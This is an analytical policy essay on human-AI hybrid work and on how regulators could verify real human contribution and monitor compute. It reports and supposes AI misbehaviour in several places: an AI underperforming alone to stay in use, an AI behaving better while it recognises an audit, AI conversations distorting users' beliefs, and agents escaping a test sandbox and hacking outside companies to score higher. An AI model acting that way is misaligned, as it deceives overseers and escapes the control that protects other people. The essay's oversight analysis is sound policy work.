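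Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sorts research and development work by how much of it AI does. By August 2026, the company's model Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude rated how automated each task was, so the percentages are rough.

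These are hybrids, and they seem to be getting faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI, according to The Rundown AI. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, it compares people using strong AI with people using weaker AI. No company has published a comparison with a research department without people, because none has one.

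### How people lose their part without anyone deciding it

As people run more agents, they can give each one less attention. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 agent workdays for each of their own workdays in October. At that rate, a researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only supervising would have about 84 minutes for each eight hours of agent work. Running several agents is less common outside OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that just over 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

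*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. People also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skill to judge it. The paper traces the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare emergencies when they are needed most.

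They also describe how the process could reinforce itself without any developer intending it. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. Tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, so training rewards the agent for producing more of them, and the next user has even less reason to look closely.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on uneven evidence. Some comes from aviation and other long-studied kinds of automation, some comes from programmers' own accounts of boredom, and one widely cited finding concerns the brain activity of people writing essays. A more directly relevant study found that experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Nobody has yet shown the whole feedback loop operating in a real product.

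Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to read, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They think rest breaks, rotating staff and regular practice without AI would slow the decline. These measures all take working time, which a competitor could save by skipping them.

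Companies may not notice when influence shifts from people to AI, because job titles stay the same. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) describes decisions that begin under human direction and end in a process the AI leads, while the same committee signs the same form. The paper offers a way to describe organisations but no data on how often this happens. Anthropic's monitoring gives one indication of the scale involved. IT之家 reports that the company's automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for a closer look and pass about 50 of them to people.

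This drift leaves the person in place, unlike unbundling, but it makes unbundling easier to justify. A firm that tested its approvers after two years of fatigue might find that they contributed nothing in the job as it had designed it, even if alert and practised people would have contributed a lot in a better-designed one.

### Task by task

| Task | Effect of including a person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
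| Choosing chess moves | Neutral at best | Strong, though draws could hide a small contribution |
| Diagnosing from written cases | Neutral or negative | Three trials with models from 2023 to 2025 |
| Supplying facts about a patient | Necessary for now | Follows from how medicine works |
| Forecasting world events | Probably positive if someone combines the forecasts well | Inferred from the tie Wilson reports; no test of mixed teams |
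| Designing experiments with a clear score | Unclear with Opus 4.8; negative if the person replaces Opus 5.5 | Jaffe and Sherburn, eight tasks |
| Deciding whether a result is real | Positive | Transcripts reviewed by Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Choosing between research proposals | Positive, if researchers' preferences are sound | Baig and colleagues; expert ratings in *IdeaTaste* |
| Finishing research jobs of two to eight hours | Positive, mainly by rescuing failures | Company figures relayed by The Rundown AI |
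| Approving an agent's steps all day | Positive at first, then declining | Argued by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Setting goals | Unknown | No experiment |

Human-AI hybrids have not yet lost to standalone AI in much of the work that matters most, but there is little evidence that they will stay ahead. People lost their lead in forecasting within about a year, and in choosing experiments within months. They keep an advantage in tasks where success is slow or hard to score, but researchers also have the most trouble judging how well people perform at these tasks.

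All these results concern people using tools. A faster connection to the computer wouldn't make a doctor weigh the AI's opinion more sensibly. An exocortex might help by giving its owner a direct sense of how confident the AI was, but nobody can test that yet.

These experiments also can't show what is lost when no human chooses the goal, because they all give participants a goal and score them on reaching it.

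## How could a regulator tell real human contribution from a nominal one?

A law that favours hybrids has to define them in a way that excludes a company that pays someone to click "approve" all day. Nobody has written such a law, but several existing rules depend on whether a person took a real part in a machine's work. These rules serve other purposes, such as safety and privacy, and they differ in what they require of the person.

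### The power to intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware that people tend to trust such systems too much, reverse the output and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

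These are mainly design requirements. The system must have a working stop button, but nobody is required to press it or change a result. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but say little about whether they realistically can at each decision. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that overseers easily become "mere rubber stampers". No court has ruled on the question because the article doesn't apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

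The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises EU institutions not to put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. This is a sensible safety rule, but it is in tension with a law meant to protect hybrids. The ideal system under this guidance leaves its overseer with little to do, so its owner would lose little by removing the overseer.

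### Influence on the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires more. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied scores and that its clients made the decisions.

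The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges worried that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the machine's work as preparation for a human decision. A court could apply the same reasoning to a supposed hybrid and examine what determined the outcome, not just who gave final approval. But close agreement between a person and a machine doesn't prove that the person did nothing, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with a machine that is usually right.

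Official guidelines therefore look at the reviewer's situation as well as the results. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the EU guidelines, under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" or offering "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The AEPD adds that the reviewer needs training, freedom from pressure, the relevant information and enough time. Someone checking 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute. The Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

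According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission proposed to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, which might have weakened it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations over the final law come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing text applies until those negotiations finish. It covers only decisions about individuals, so it would not cover an AI that chose a company's products or shipping routes.

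### Creative control

American copyright law requires the most human contribution. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture made by his "Creativity Machine", listing the machine as its only author. Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, wrote for a federal appeals court that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), so the ruling stands.

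The case was easy because Thaler had written on his copyright application that the machine created the picture autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this because he hadn't raised it with the Copyright Office, so the judges never decided how much a person has to do to be an author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human authorship requirement will have little practical effect. One reason to agree is that few applicants will be as candid as Thaler, and an operator illegally running standalone AI would have even less reason to admit it.

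The U.S. Copyright Office has gone further than the court. According to its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a person "determined sufficient expressive elements", for example by arranging or modifying it. Writing prompts isn't enough, because with current technology prompts alone don't give "sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). The office illustrated this with an AI-generated picture of a cat. The prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, colouring or pose, or the human hand that appeared for no reason, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

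To assess a hybrid's result, an inspector could list the features that matter and ask which of them the person determined. This works for a picture, where anyone can see the features, but it would be much harder for a trading strategy with thousands of parts.

### Control over weapons

In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats ask for "meaningful human control". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sharkey's 2019 conditions for it include keeping the power to suspend an attack, and that the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns wanted the idea to guide the use of AI generally. Because the standard is only proposed, no case law settles its meaning. A US Defense Department directive, reissued in 2023, uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who releases a drone to patrol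 for a week has exercised judgment once, and the directive leaves open whether that is enough.

This test can become meaningless when a system acts too quickly for a person to intervene. Someone authorized to suspend an attack cannot really do so if it is over before they understand what is happening. The AEPD makes the same point about civilian decisions such as refusing a passenger a flight, where the harm may be done before a reviewer can act.

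| Rule | What it asks of the person | What happens if nobody meets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Power to overrule or stop the system, and enough understanding to use that power | Once the article applies, the provider can't lawfully sell the high-risk system in the EU |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence on the decision | The decision is unlawful unless consent, a contract or a statute allows it |
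| US copyright | Creative control over the result | Anyone may copy the work |
| Meaningful human control of weapons | At least the power to suspend an attack | No agreed penalty |

A person's mere presence satisfies none of these rules, at least on paper. Article 22 is the closest to what a hybrid law would need, because its test is whether the person affected the outcome. Copyright offers a gentler way to enforce such a law. Anyone may use a machine without human help, but the result doesn't get valuable copyright protection. This resembles the rewards for approved AI in Lo and Zhao's model.

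### The removal test

A hybrid law would also need measurements. The most direct is the removal test, which comes down to a subtraction:

human contribution = result of the hybrid − result of the AI alone

The result could be profit, correct diagnoses or anything else that both the hybrid and the AI alone can produce. If it is profit after the person's salary, the owner can use it to see whether unbundling would make more money.

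Small contributions are hard to detect. Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, for example, couldn't show whether the experts had helped. Suppose an AI succeeds at 90% of its jobs alone and 92% with a person. A regulator would need about 3,200 jobs done by the AI alone and another 3,200 done with a person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rare contributions are even harder to detect. If a person prevents one disaster in every 10,000 jobs, an inspector would have to watch about 30,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one prevented.

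Owners could also cheat by giving the AI poor instructions when it runs alone, so that the person looks useful. Even with good instructions, the AI might underperform alone if it had learned that doing so kept it in use. An independent team could try to get the best performance out of the AI, but the team would need access to the owner's model and trade secrets.

The test is also awkward because it requires someone to run pure AI, which the law forbids. The regulator would have to license short, isolated trials, and the owner would learn from each one exactly how much money they could make by breaking the law.

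### Cheaper measures

The override rate is the share of the AI's proposals that a person changes. The EDPS suggests tracking it and recording every override for analysis. But the rate counts changes whether or not they help. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 decisions, of which the AI got 50 wrong. The person corrects 30 mistakes but spoils 40 decisions that were right. The override rate is 7%, which looks healthy, but the hybrid makes ten more mistakes than the AI alone. An operator who needed a higher rate could tell staff to change every tenth proposal. The rate also misses any influence a person has before the AI makes its proposal, for example by describing what they want.

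Tests with planted errors are harder to game. The EDPS recommends regularly inserting anomalies, where this can be done without harm, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. Since the inspector knows which proposals are faulty, a few planted errors are enough to expose someone who approves everything. A person who normally catches four in five would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries.

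Testing people with planted errors measures their alertness, and the value of alertness depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. Someone who catches 80% of errors prevents 40 mistakes in 1,000 decisions if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but less than one if it is wrong once in 1,000. Operators could also have a second AI look for the planted errors and tell the person what to click.

An inspector could compare the time a person spends on each decision with the time needed to understand it. Someone who gets through 21 pages a minute, like the AEPD's imaginary reviewer, can't be reading them. But spending longer doesn't prove that a person is contributing, because they could keep each report open for an hour while doing something else. Requiring a minimum time would penalise experts who recognise a problem at a glance. It would also slow down every honest hybrid, adding to the handicap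 that the law is supposed to offset.

Another approach is to divide the credit. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, imagines the members of a team arriving in random order. Each gets credit for what they add on arrival, averaged over all the orders. With one person and one AI, and no output when both are absent, the person's share is

½ × (result of the person alone) + ½ × (result of both − result of the AI alone)

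Suppose the person alone would earn 40, the AI alone 90 and the two together 100. The person's share is ½ × 40 + ½ × 10 = 25, and the AI's is 75. The removal test gives the person only 10, because it leaves out what they could earn alone.

The Shapley value is a poor test of whether a hybrid is empty, though it may be a fair way to divide earnings. If the two together earned 85, the person would be lowering the team's earnings, yet their share would still be 17.5. It wouldn't reach zero until the hybrid's earnings fell to 50, far below what the AI earns alone. Large teams also have too many combinations to test, since a team of 20 people and AI agents can form more than a million groups.

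Signed logs and proof that a living person was present provide supporting evidence. Software can record every proposal, edit and approval with the time and a digital signature made with the person's secret key. A good log shows that nobody has altered the record and that whoever signed it had the key. The person could give the key to the AI, so the software might also require a fingerprint or face scan before each signature. The regulator would then know that a living person approved the decision, but that person might be reading from a script written by the AI.

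### People kept for show

All these measures have a problem when the person adds nothing or makes the results worse. Suppose an AI alone earns 100. A hybrid whose manager thinks about every decision earns 90, because thinking takes time and the manager is sometimes wrong. A hybrid whose manager approves everything unread earns 98, losing only the manager's salary.

If the law requires a hybrid to outperform its AI working alone, it bans every hybrid in which the person doesn't improve the result, whether the person's contribution is real or nominal. That includes the hybrids the law was written to protect. The hybrids that pass don't need protection, because their owners have no reason to run the AI without the person.

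If the law requires only that a person be present, both the real hybrid and the nominal one are legal. The nominal hybrid earns eight more and takes business from the real one. The law would then replace standalone AI with a nearly identical system that also employs people who pretend to contribute. Owners would prefer this to following the law's intent, and the employees might too, since the work is easy.

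The thoughtful manager affects what the AI does, as the definition of a hybrid requires, and the other doesn't. Planted errors can reveal this difference, since the thoughtful manager catches most of them and the other catches none, even though both managers lower the earnings. To keep people from getting the answers from a second AI, inspectors could periodically test their decisions without the system, which is another item on the EDPS checklist. This wouldn't show whether people use their skill on an ordinary day, so unannounced tests at work would still be necessary.

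An operator could also cheat by offering choices that don't matter. The AI could present eight plans of nearly equal value and let the manager pick. The manager's choice would change what the company did, and the log would be genuine, but the operator would lose almost nothing by allowing it. Inspectors would have to judge whether the options differed in ways that anyone cared about.

A test of human influence would also protect people who make results worse. In some industries this would only raise prices. In medicine it could protect a hybrid that misdiagnoses more patients than its AI would alone. Lawmakers could exempt such work, but each exemption would let pure AI grow in another industry.

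### Measuring goals and vetoes

Defenders of hybrids can reply that a score is the wrong way to judge people, because someone has to decide what counts as a good score. Suppose a shipping manager forbids a route through waters where whales breed, and fuel costs rise by 3%. The removal test counts this as a loss if it measures profit, but the AI alone might have done worse at achieving what the manager wants. On this view, the human's role is to set goals and hold a veto, and a regulator should look for contribution in the person's choices.

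Copyright law gives this reply little support. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* reports that the Copyright Office compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, which don't make the customer an author however detailed they are. But the office was deciding who created the work, whereas a hybrid law would depend on who directed it, and a patron who tells an artist what to paint does direct the work. The stronger objection is that a goal can be too vague to direct much. If an owner tells an AI to make money and leaves for ten years, the AI will act much like any other profit-seeking AI.

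One audit would check how well the AI could predict the person's choices. If it can predict a choice between two plans 97% of the time, the choice supplies on average about a fifth of a bit of information, compared with one bit for a completely unpredictable choice. But people with firm principles are predictable too, so the manager who protects whales would fail the audit.

A swap test avoids this problem. The inspector keeps the AI the same and replaces the person, or the person's stated goals, with others from the same trade. If ten managers with different values all end up with almost the same plan, the person has little influence. If only one manager's plan keeps ships out of the breeding grounds, that manager is influencing the plan, even if the choice was predictable. The test is expensive and needs substitutes whose values really differ. It would also fail some sincere people who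 want what everyone else wants.

A veto is harder to assess because it may never be used. Someone who hasn't stopped the AI for a year may have been satisfied, not paying attention or afraid of losing their job. Inspectors could test the veto by ordering a halt without warning and timing how long the machine takes to stop. The EDPS wants operators to be able to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal, and the AEPD warns against employers who limit how many decisions a reviewer may dispute. Inspectors could check for reprisals and for such limits. They would then know whether the veto worked and whether using it was safe, but not whether the person would ever want to use it.

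The hardest case is an AI that changes what the person wants. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found real conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality. The users rated those conversations favourably. So an inspector can't tell whether people's choices are their own just by asking them.

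A regulator could ask people to record their goals before they see the AI's advice and then check how far those goals move. Good advice can change people's goals too, so to separate learning from manipulation, the regulator could randomly vary what the AI recommends while keeping the facts the same. Suppose 70 out of 100 managers choose plan X when the AI recommends it, but only 40 out of another 100 do when it recommends plan Y. The recommendation alone then accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. Human advisers also sway people, so the law would need a standard for acceptable influence, such as that of an ordinary human adviser in the same role.

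Inspectors running such an experiment can't responsibly have the AI recommend a bad plan for a real hospital or ship, so they would have to use options that were about equally good. People are probably easiest to sway when they have little reason to prefer either option, so the experiment could make the AI's influence on choices that matter look larger than it is. An AI that recognised the experiment could also behave better until it ended.

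These audits would be practical for a manager who uses an AI through a screen, but less so as the connection between person and machine gets closer. Someone who has consulted an AI since childhood has no goals from before they used it to compare with their present ones. If an exocortex is part of its owner's mind, as the extended-mind argument allows, inspectors couldn't record the owner's goals before the machine had influenced them, and they couldn't vary its advice without altering the person they were assessing.

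## What the monitoring would have to watch, and whether it can

Audits of a manager's attention or influence work only on systems that inspectors know about. The AI police would also have to find unregistered systems, which is harder under a law favouring hybrids than under a general ban on advanced AI. Under a general ban, a powerful model running on a rack of chips is proof of an offence. A law favouring hybrids allows such a model to run as part of a hybrid but not without a person, and the chips, electricity bill and software can be the same in both cases.

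Researchers have mostly studied how to verify limits on training new models, rather than a law protecting hybrids. The most developed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would act before dangerous models exist. Once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require "more invasive measures". A law protecting hybrids would require control of inference from the start, and for as long as it was in force.

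It would also lose the fallback in Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would require owners to switch off a group of chips if inspectors can't verify what they're doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, likewise treats complete shutdown as the last resort that always works. But switching off the chips would also disable lawful hybrids, and any hidden pure AI would then face less competition.

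Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They list 34 kinds of measure, none of which checks whether a person influences the work.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

Chip production is the easiest thing to watch. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips at those plants and follow each one to its buyer, which would intrude on a few companies rather than on the public. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

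Factory inspectors would miss the chips already sold, and they would learn nothing about what buyers do with new ones. Small leaks would also matter, because production is so large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and other trends in AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026. If one in a thousand were diverted, a defector would have the equivalent of 2,000 H100s.

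The next step is to track where chips are. The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Each government would have to update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice of any planned chip transfer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, but it would expose the commercial plans of every company that rents or buys computing power.

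A register lists only what governments declare. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists.

Chips could also report how much computation they perform. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that sends its computation totals to the organisation responsible for it and to an international agency, which could lower the permitted total as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that a competent state couldn't secretly defeat. Even perfect meters couldn't show whether an AI was working as part of a hybrid, because it can use the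 same amount of computation with a person as without one.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors would look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis shows that the visible signs disappear quickly as a site shrinks. They measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100 chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What shows from outside | Chance of finding it |
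|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large building with heavy cooling | Good, even if the owner tries to hide it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that are unusual on so small a building | Fairly good, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Poor |

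One automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Electricity records don't solve this problem, because a 10 MW site's power use looks much like that of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a 0.1 MW site is one of millions of similar commercial customers. Satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission, while getting electricity records requires the utility's help and flying drones requires access to the country's airspace.

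The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state works hard to conceal them.

Small sites are a bigger problem for a hybrid law than for a limit on training, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, a site with 1,000 could run 125 copies around the clock.

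### Training runs and copied models

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations a computer performs. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first review the code and data. Two of the other proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10<sup>27</sup>, and one sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>. Few companies would welcome foreign inspectors reading their training code. The inspections would cover the training of new models but not how anyone used a finished one.

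Some of the treaty's technical measures would allow what a hybrid law forbids. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest linking chips with slow cables, which would let them run models but not train them. Chips linked this way could still run standalone AI.

Regulators could instead use control over training to make models depend on people. For example, developers might have to train each model to stop and wait for a human decision at certain points. But a defector might be able to remove this behavior with a little more training. The MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to report training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and 16 unmonitored H100s can perform that much computation in about a week.

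Instead of training a model, a defector can copy an existing one's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could require companies to log every access to the weights and to encrypt them so that they work only on registered chips. These measures would not catch copies taken from the company before the rules began. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above their limit by mid-2025 and accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose developers released the weights. Inspection is also risky for the developer, because someone with enough access to check the weights may have enough to steal them.

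### Watching systems while they run

The offence itself happens only while a model is running. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the most detailed records for this stage. Each AI company would log every job on its chips, including its user, model, data and chip-hours, and auditors would check the log. This is meant to limit the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They don't think the basic version could withstand companies with a strong reason to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

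A hybrid regulator could build on such a log but would need to divide the jobs differently, because "serving customers" includes both a lawyer who rewrites half of what the AI drafts and a firm whose agents work unattended for months. Even an error of 6% could leave 60,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for at a company with a million.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a workload, the thing that verifiers inspect, as a computer program. Whether a person steers the work is not a property of the program, so inspectors could rerun a declared job, confirm that every operation matched the log, and still not know whether the instructions came from a person or from a second AI posing as one.

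To find out whether a person manages an AI in name only, enforcers would have to watch the person as well as the machine. They might plant errors and run unannounced tests wherever the person works, which is often at home. This is the most intrusive measure on the list, and it would fall mainly on people who were obeying the law. Its danger to liberty is one reason to ask whether enforcement is worthwhile at all.

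Monitoring would also be a huge job. In the growth model, if pure AI's resources grow 0.5 a year faster than hybrids' and the police confiscate everything they find, they must catch the average defector at least once every two years. If an audit recognises half of the nominal hybrids it examines, every registered system needs an audit about once a year. If pure AI's growth advantage is 2 a year instead of 0.5, every system needs about four audits a year.

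These rates are averages, which can mislead here. If a tenth of defectors hide where inspectors never look, catching the other nine tenths works only for a while, because the hidden tenth keeps growing at its full rate until it makes up most of the pure AI in the world.

The defector may also be the AI itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test. An agent that did this from inside a lawful hybrid would become pure AI running on someone else's computers, and its former human partner and the computers' owner might not know.

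### People who know

Governments could also interview the people with the skills to advance frontier AI and protect those who report violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough to make this practical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that the treaty needs such measures because AI would still improve through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power. The treaty could also restrict research that would undermine verification, such as ways to train one model across many scattered sites.

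Many more people know how to run a finished model than how to improve one, so interviews with researchers would catch few illegal operators. But a hybrid law creates a new kind of witness, because a company that pays 200 people to approve decisions they don't read has 200 employees who know it is cheating. A large reward might persuade one of them to report it, even if that meant losing an easy job. A company that uses no people has no such witnesses. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that small sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces.

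### How a fixed threshold ages

Rules based on training computation also weaken with time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take

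10<sup>26</sup> / 6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>

in five years. The table shows what this would mean for someone with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. It uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that such a cluster performs 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 7.3 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s | Operations needed at threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
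|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 200 years | 10<sup>26</sup> | 200 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 33 years | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 67 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 11 months | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 years |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 9 days | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 months |

Nobody knows whether either rate will last for five years, and some methods that save operations in a large data centre may not work on a small cluster. The direction is hardly in doubt, though, and the starting point may already be too high. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes an American export rule that proposed 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as the level at which a model needed special controls. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced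 the frontier, took less than that to train, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figure really bad news for treaties that rely on verifying computation. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the models, not all, so the most powerful ones may have taken more. That is a fair correction, but it gives regulators little comfort, because a defector doesn't need the most powerful model to do most jobs.

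Lowering the threshold every year would keep the same abilities under control, but it would also cover many more developers. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from such counts that regulators must either cope with a great many models or raise the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating thresholds and using other measures alongside them.

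One measure the monitoring could track is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor AI well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a limit on loss would stay useful for longer than a limit on the number of operations used in training. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't reflect the skills models learn in the second stage, such as writing code and solving science problems. Inspectors would also have to find a model before they could measure its loss.

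The MIRI draft would ban research into better training methods, to slow the fall in the number of chips a defector needs. Members of a hybrid regime would find this ban harder to accept, because they would have to stop improving the AI in their hybrids and give up the progress that many people wanted from merging. If they kept improving it, they would also reduce the number of chips a defector needs.

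### The frontier moves too

Better algorithms help lawful hybrids as well as defectors. In five years, someone with a few chips might be able to build one of today's frontier models, but large companies will have something much better by then. On this view, the police can ignore small defectors, because dominance depends on relative strength.

The growth of data centres gives this argument some support. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for five years, the largest site's capacity would grow about 380-fold, and a defector's hidden site that stayed the same size would fall behind by the same factor.

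Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A defector could therefore grow by renting ordinary capacity under a false description instead of hiding in a container.

Hybrids also can't turn all their extra computing power into speed. In the earlier example of a 1,000-hour project, the hybrid finished in 59.5 hours, 50 of which were the person's, and pure AI finished in ten. If speed is proportional to computing power, a defector running pure AI with a sixth as much would finish in 60 hours, about the same as the hybrid. Giving the hybrid a hundred times more chips would only cut its time to about 50 hours, the time the person needs. The hybrid could use those chips to run a cleverer model or take on more projects, so a large enough lead in computing power would still help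 a lot, though it would help least in trading and combat.

The argument also doesn't cover dangers that a pure AI could pose without being ahead of hybrids. A pure AI that could help design a virus in 2031 would be just as dangerous if hybrids had better models, unless hybrids had used those models to build defences. So the argument works better for someone who wants to protect hybrids' share of the economy than for someone who wants to merge with AI for safety.

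### What people are asking governments to do

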